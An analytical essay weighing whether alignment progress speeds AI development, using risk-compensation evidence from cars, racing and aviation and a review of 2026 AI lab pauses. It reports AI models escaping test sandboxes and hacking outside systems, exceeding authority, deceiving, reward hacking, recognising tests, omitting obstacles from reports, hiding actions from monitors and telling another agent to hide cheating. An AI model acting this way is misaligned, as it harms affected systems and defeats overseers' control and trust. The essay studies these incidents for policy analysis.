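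Even people who care only about safety can disagree about what to do with promising data. One argument for approving self-driving cars sooner is that human drivers kill people while regulators wait. Schneier relates an opposing argument that compares the cars to a new cancer drug. People also die of cancer during a drug trial, but nobody takes that as a reason to skip the trial. Schneier finds both arguments compelling. Good news about alignment could divide people in the same way.

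### Safer cars and riskier drivers

Drivers provide older evidence about how people respond to safety improvements. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes responses that undo part of an improvement, all of it, or more than all of it. A simple measure is

share undone = 1 − (actual fall in harm ÷ fall expected if behaviour had not changed)

If engineers expect new brakes to reduce deaths by 20 percent and deaths fall by 15 percent, drivers have undone a quarter of the expected benefit. If that share is above 1, the improvement has left people worse off.

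The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate in 1975. In the 1960s the United States had begun to require seat belts, steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that these rules should have reduced road deaths by about 17 percent. Peltzman used data from 1947 to 1965 to work out how the death rate depended on things like income, speed, alcohol use and the number of young drivers. He then predicted what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower.

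By that estimate, the share undone was close to 1. Peltzman's data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more crashes without deaths. One would expect this if better-protected drivers took more risks. His comparison of states did not show the same pattern.

His conclusion depends on accurately predicting what would have happened without the rules, and a small error could hide a 17 percent improvement. Later researchers looked for more direct evidence. Leon Robertson compared cars built before and after the rules took effect and concluded in 1981 that the rules had saved many lives without a matching rise in pedestrian deaths. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied seat belt laws, which American states introduced at different times. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the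 federal government had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers killed more people outside their cars.

Other research supports Peltzman. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working but notice seat belts much less, which may be one reason the results differ. The research as a whole suggests that drivers are more likely to compensate partly than fully for most car safety measures.

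### Racing drivers

Trammell cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, as apparently strong evidence of a large response. Races make a better test than ordinary roads because officials record every crash and everyone knows when the cars changed. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) examined how car safety affected the number of crashes and found that drivers raced more recklessly as serious injury became less likely, but not by enough to cancel the added protection.

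Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR's decision to make head and neck restraints compulsory in October 2001, eight months after the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. They found more crashes after the change but far fewer serious injuries to drivers. No driver died in a race in NASCAR's top series in the next two decades, partly because of other measures, such as softer barriers around the tracks. Even here, where drivers clearly changed how they raced, the response undid only part of the benefit for the drivers themselves.

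Trammell attributes the difference between racing and ordinary driving to how much people gain from taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while a commuter saves a few minutes. His more extreme example is heroin, which is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol but has far fewer users, presumably because it is so dangerous. A harmless version would attract a great many new users, whereas making alcohol slightly safer would have much less effect.

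Like racing drivers, AI developers could gain a great deal from a small lead over rivals. This suggests that safety improvements would make them speed up more than commuters do. But a racing driver can usually go faster by pressing the accelerator, while an AI developer may already be using every chip it can buy. If chip supply limits developers' speed, they are holding back less for safety, so safety improvements would speed them up less. Evidence on whether safety problems have ever made AI developers hold back is therefore more informative than any comparison with racing.

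### Aircraft

Flying shows how safety improvements can increase harm before reducing it. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and very few people would die in crashes. The first improvements made flying safe enough to become popular, so deaths rose. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from offsetting that safety by taking more risk.

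Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39, or 97 percent. Passenger numbers grew roughly tenfold between the two periods, so total deaths would have fallen by about three quarters. By the formula above, growth in flying undid roughly a quarter of the benefit. Most of this growth was probably due to higher incomes and cheaper tickets, so the growth caused by greater safety undid even less.

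If AI follows the same pattern, the effect of safety work depends on where AI is on the curve. Current chatbots may be like modern airliners, which people already use widely, so further safety work mostly makes them safer. AGI may be more like the aircraft of 1910, with the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues described still ahead.

### Where the analogies fail

Car crashes are visible and local, and similar ones happen often enough for engineers to study. A company that wrongly believes its cars are safe will probably find out within months, after harm to a few people. A person who is wrongly reassured about AGI might not get a second chance. This strengthens the worry about publicity, because mistaken confidence would do more damage before anyone corrected it. In a comment quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun accepts that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people,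 as cars and planes have, but says it "will not wipe out humanity". Anyone who agrees with him can treat false reassurance as a routine engineering problem.

Cars also don't try to pass their safety tests. Willison (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who imagines Ford publishing a paper on the "car as an adversary". In it, Ford says it can't rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and calls this a long-term research challenge. The joke works because no carmaker has this problem. An AI that behaves well only because it recognises a test could produce a record as impressive as Waymo's and still be dangerous. This also strengthens the worry, because good results would be weaker evidence of safety but just as convincing to the public.

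Those who take risks with cars usually suffer much of the resulting harm themselves. A reckless driver may die, and Cruise lost its business after injuring one person. An AI developer would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. It is therefore less likely to be holding back out of fear, so good news about alignment would remove less restraint. But if customers or governments are holding it back and good news reassures them, the developer has less reason of its own to be careful.

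Mistaken approval is harder to reverse for AGI than for self-driving cars. California withdrew Cruise's permit within about three weeks of the crash, but regulators can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it, and an AI that had escaped human control would not obey an order to shut down. But proof of safety can bring driverless taxis to a city sooner only because someone has the power to refuse them. Where developers can train and use an AI without a regulator's approval, good news about alignment can't speed up that approval. More regulation would reduce the danger from reckless developers, but it would also create more approvals that reassuring news could speed up.

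In the 2019 forum discussion, another participant pointed out a different way in which AGI is unlike cars. A company that builds a safe car still has to compete with other carmakers, but a company that builds a sufficiently powerful safe AGI might use it to control or buy its rivals. Winning the AGI race would therefore be worth far more than winning any car market, which gives developers a stronger reason to use added safety to move faster. Rose replied that the argument assumes a sudden jump in AI capabilities, whereas Christiano expected gradual progress in which the first human-level AI would give its owner only a modest advantage.

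The most important difference for the timing of AGI is that an AI used only inside a company can help build its successor, while a car kept on a closed track can't help design the next one. News that reassures city officials can bring a taxi service forward by years, and everyone can see the permit and the cars on the street. If good news about alignment persuaded a laboratory to trust its agents with research, people outside the company might not notice.

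## Whether safety problems have held AI developers back

The reassurance effect depends on safety problems holding AI developers back. Philip Trammell saw little such restraint in 2024 but thought it might grow. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most advanced models and had withheld one it had planned to release. Anthropic had paused part of its training and delayed work on new models. But Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to pause, and President Trump had refused to slow the industry down.

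Whether alignment progress could end a delay depends on what caused it. A company that stops training because its computers are insecure can restart once its engineers have secured them, regardless of progress on alignment. If it stops because its model deceives people, a method that prevents deception could let it restart.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

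On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack, because Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. This may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slow work on one of its models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI reported on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale. They wanted better safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had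 always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Evidence of alignment was therefore a stated condition for continuing, which means that alignment progress could in principle have shortened the delay. But OpenAI also wanted stronger isolation and monitoring. If security work takes s days and alignment work takes a days, and staff do both at once, the delay lasts

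max(s, a) days.

Suppose the security work takes 24 days and the alignment work takes 15 (both figures are invented). Finishing the alignment work a week earlier would not bring the restart forward. Without knowing which work took longer, outsiders can't tell whether an alignment breakthrough would have made a difference in August.

Alignment results had a clearer role in Astra's release. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and used them to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. In another test, Astra never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked one of its actions. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date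 and began releasing it on 3 September.

This sequence fits the first three premises of the argument that visible success brings AGI sooner. OpenAI's leaders held a model back over problems they could see, received evidence that those problems were under control, and released it. But the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company published the figures after concluding that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the publicity did not cause that decision, though it may have reassured customers and officials.

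OpenAI also gave reasons other than alignment. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that could stop the model if it misbehaved. It had reason not to rely on the alignment tests alone, because a model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

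Some of the slowdown outlasted the pause. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many research jobs remained on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running it. Gan's model gives a rough upper limit on how much this slows research. If a laboratory used all its research computing to run monitored models, a fixed supply of chips would do 1/1.2, or 83 percent, as much work. With ε at one half, research would slow by about 9 percent, a loss of roughly a month of progress per year. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because much of a laboratory's computing power goes to training rather than to running monitored models. A company that became more confident in its models' alignment could reduce this monitoring without announcing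 anything.

### The September pause

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

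The evidence that ended this pause was almost entirely about containment. A better alignment method would not have fixed the software, so news of one would probably have done little to shorten the pause.

Outsiders also had to take much of the evidence on trust. On 22 October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

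Containment depends partly on alignment, however. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it attributes this policy to the current state of alignment research, the state of its monitoring systems, and the security of the internet. The company relies heavily on isolation during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. Convincing alignment progress could therefore lead it to loosen the isolation, which might make some training easier or more useful.

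### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. According to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

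This is the best example of an alignment problem holding a developer back, because the delay didn't depend on a break-in and no security fix could end it. But OpenAI cancelled only a public release, and could still use the model in its own research. The decision is therefore better evidence about restraint in deployment than about the speed of progress towards AGI.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the company would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, customers missed one version, but GPT-6.2 was not delayed.

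GPT-6.2 Astra was not clearly better aligned than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI's test report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results less convincing. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users. Comparable scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would show how much OpenAI had improved this before releasing GPT-6.2.

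OpenAI seems to have needed only a model that its own reviewers considered good enough, not a breakthrough, to resume releases. It had such a model about seven weeks later. Jackson argued that a private company should not make such a decision alone. California's regulators could take Cruise's cars off the road, but OpenAI's leaders both stopped the release of GPT-6.1 and approved its successor, so reassuring news would have had to convince only them.

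### Anthropic's delays

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. The company told Axios that it did this to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

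Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they may have explained away evidence that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, since the models were willing to cause real harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic built a system to detect and block escape attempts, then resumed most of the training while it was still investigating both alignment failures. Some environments stayed closed until staff could review them or improve the system.

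The alignment failures contributed to the pause, but Anthropic did not wait to solve them. Better monitoring was enough for most of the work to continue. An alignment breakthrough might have allowed an earlier restart, but training did not stay stopped for long without one.

Anthropic had also slowed down before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training for a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly. By spring its staff were producing new training environments faster than they could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them. The freeze did not apply to training itself, and the repairs probably made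 later training more productive as well as safer.

To test whether such repairs matter, Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to escape and attack other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's production models did. This is some evidence that the April freeze prevented worse incidents.

Security concerns caused another slowdown that spring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new product features. According to Veja, the company also withheld its Mythos model in April because the model was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derivative under tighter restrictions in June.

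The longest known delay came later, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, by six weeks for new advanced models. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because every later stage depends on pretraining, delaying it is more likely to slow development than cancelling a release.

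The table compares the four delays whose causes and endings the companies described in most detail.

| Delay | Main cause | What stopped | How long | What allowed the company to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | New safety and security requirements |
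| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Security repairs and no internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Public release | Permanently, with a successor after seven weeks | A successor that OpenAI judged good enough |
| Anthropic, summer | Models entered real systems during tests | Hacking tests and riskier training environments | Briefly to several weeks, longer for some | Better monitoring and isolation |

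OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days. The lost progress could be less than that, because smaller-scale training continued in August, or more, because some research stayed on hold after the pause ended. Still, the pauses were a real setback for a company in a race, though a small one compared with the months that would make a difference in Gan's model.

### Safety cases before training

On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given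 context. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complications. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

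A rule like this makes alignment evidence a formal part of the decision to continue training, so better evidence could bring approval sooner. A developer would still have to show that its own model was safe. It could use a published alignment method to do so, but a headline about another company's model would be little help. The rule might therefore make developers respond more to real progress and less to publicity.

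Wei Dai's worry about hidden problems would remain. The people who write a safety case can address only the dangers they have thought of, and a long document may give their managers more confidence than a short test report would. OpenAI also keeps the judgement largely within the organisation. An internal safety group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

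### Evidence that the brake is weak

Anthropic once made a clearer commitment than any of these, pledging to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had always been less binding than many people thought, because earlier versions of the policy let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

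The new condition depends on how Anthropic compares with its rivals. If it is level with them, an unsolved alignment problem no longer commits it to stop, and solving the problem would not release it from any promise. This supports the view that competition already leaves developers so little restraint that good news about alignment would make little difference. However, most of Anthropic's known delays came after it dropped the pledge. Its written policy became weaker in the same year that its conduct became more cautious, so neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

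In September, Altman criticised companies that say they will slow down or act responsibly only if others do, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI later said that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had not known whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI was defending its reputation in both statements, but the pause shows that it was willing to stop briefly without an agreement.

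Customers have sometimes shown less caution than developers. On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Six days later the US Department of Defense, one of the world's largest buyers, announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department had presumably been preparing the contracts for some time, and offensive posts are a different problem from an AI that escapes control. But if such a public alignment failure did not delay the deal with xAI, good news about alignment could have done little to speed it up.

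The US government showed little sign of restraint either. At the end of September the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also argued for continued rapid development. Trump already opposed limits on AI, so he would hardly need an alignment success to persuade him to remove them.

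Investors kept backing OpenAI after its pauses. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had put off its stock market listing until the following year. Some investors might have paid more for a company with fewer incidents, but safety problems had not cut off its funding.

Late in the year, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their companies to do more. They said that unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). They were discussing whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not remove the risks.

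### Whether good news has loosened restraint

Early in 2026, before most of these delays, some researchers had become much more optimistic about alignment. Transformer described their reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they seem to pick up an understanding of human values, which researchers once thought they would have to teach them. Progress has also been gradual enough for developers to make mistakes, learn from them and try again. Researchers can now create small examples of misalignment in real models and test remedies on them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also said that basic methods of using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected.

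This optimism had limits, especially among people close to the leading companies. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, said researchers were still working on "easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expected many methods to fail once models reached that level. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thought safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation.

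In the months that followed, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down more, after their models had attacked real systems. This suggests that general optimism wasn't enough to prevent delays, and that actual failures influenced the companies more than encouraging research did. The optimism could still have had an effect, for example by making executives comfortable with two-week pauses when they might otherwise have insisted on two months.

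Anthropic's experience shows that good results can mislead. In May it announced that its models no longer blackmailed anyone in a well-known test, and in July it reported the break-ins. It later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and called the field "unsettled science". Anthropic had given caveats in May, but anyone who relaxed a precaution because of the blackmail result would have done so shortly before the break-ins became public.

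OpenAI made the clearest link between alignment progress and the pace of development around the start of December 2026, when Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers could adjust these limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques improved, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Before crossing each limit, a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards.

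Under such a system, alignment progress would bring more capable AI sooner by design. Companies would behave somewhat like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model that advance only as fast as a safety threshold rises. Exaggerated results could likewise raise the limit too early. Altman and Brockman addressed part of this danger by arguing that people could lose control even of a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded their understanding. Alignment progress alone would therefore not justify going further.

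The proposal also needs a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders could not check them. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits.

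Altman and Brockman were describing how alignment progress should affect the pace in future. They were not citing a recent success as a reason to go faster now. OpenAI and Anthropic justified restarting training in August by pointing to their own safeguards, not to other people's published alignment results. Publicity about alignment therefore has no visible role in those decisions, though private test results clearly affect at least the release of models.

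Publicity can also work in the opposite direction. In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports on misbehaviour by its models, and warned that the industry had not solved key alignment problems. One of the first six reports described an unreleased model that gave an agent unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide its cheating. Regular reports like these would make people less likely to conclude from any single success that the danger had passed.

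### What would have happened otherwise

None of these cases shows how quickly the companies would have moved if safety had been no concern. During a pause, staff can plan experiments, analyse earlier results or repair systems they will need later, so an 11-day stop may delay progress by less than 11 days. The delay may also be longer, if a missed training run holds up everything that depends on it. Rivals could have slowed down because the incidents frightened them too, or sped up to take advantage.

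The companies' motives are also uncertain. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers as well as the danger of losing control of AI, and both companies were considering stock market listings. A company that pauses to protect its reputation will probably restart when the public seems satisfied, so it could be more sensitive to good publicity than one that fears a catastrophe.

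The public record also depends on what companies choose to reveal. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so its earlier statement had given outsiders little idea of how much it was slowing down. CNA reported that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring but decided not to disclose it. Companies may be even less willing to announce that they considered a pause and decided against it.

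Most importantly, a reassurance effect could leave no evidence. If encouraging test results convince executives that a model is safe, they never delay it, so there is no pause to study. The known cases are therefore mostly ones in which bad news interrupted development, and they are little help in estimating how often good news prevented an interruption.

Developers could make the effect of alignment progress easier to detect by announcing in advance their conditions for resuming training. Suppose a company said that it had finished the necessary security work and would resume training only when its model tried to escape in fewer than 1 percent of tests. If a newly published method then reduced the rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and the company restarted the next day, alignment progress would be the obvious cause. If the company instead restarted because of the news, before testing its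 own model, that would be evidence that publicity had an effect.
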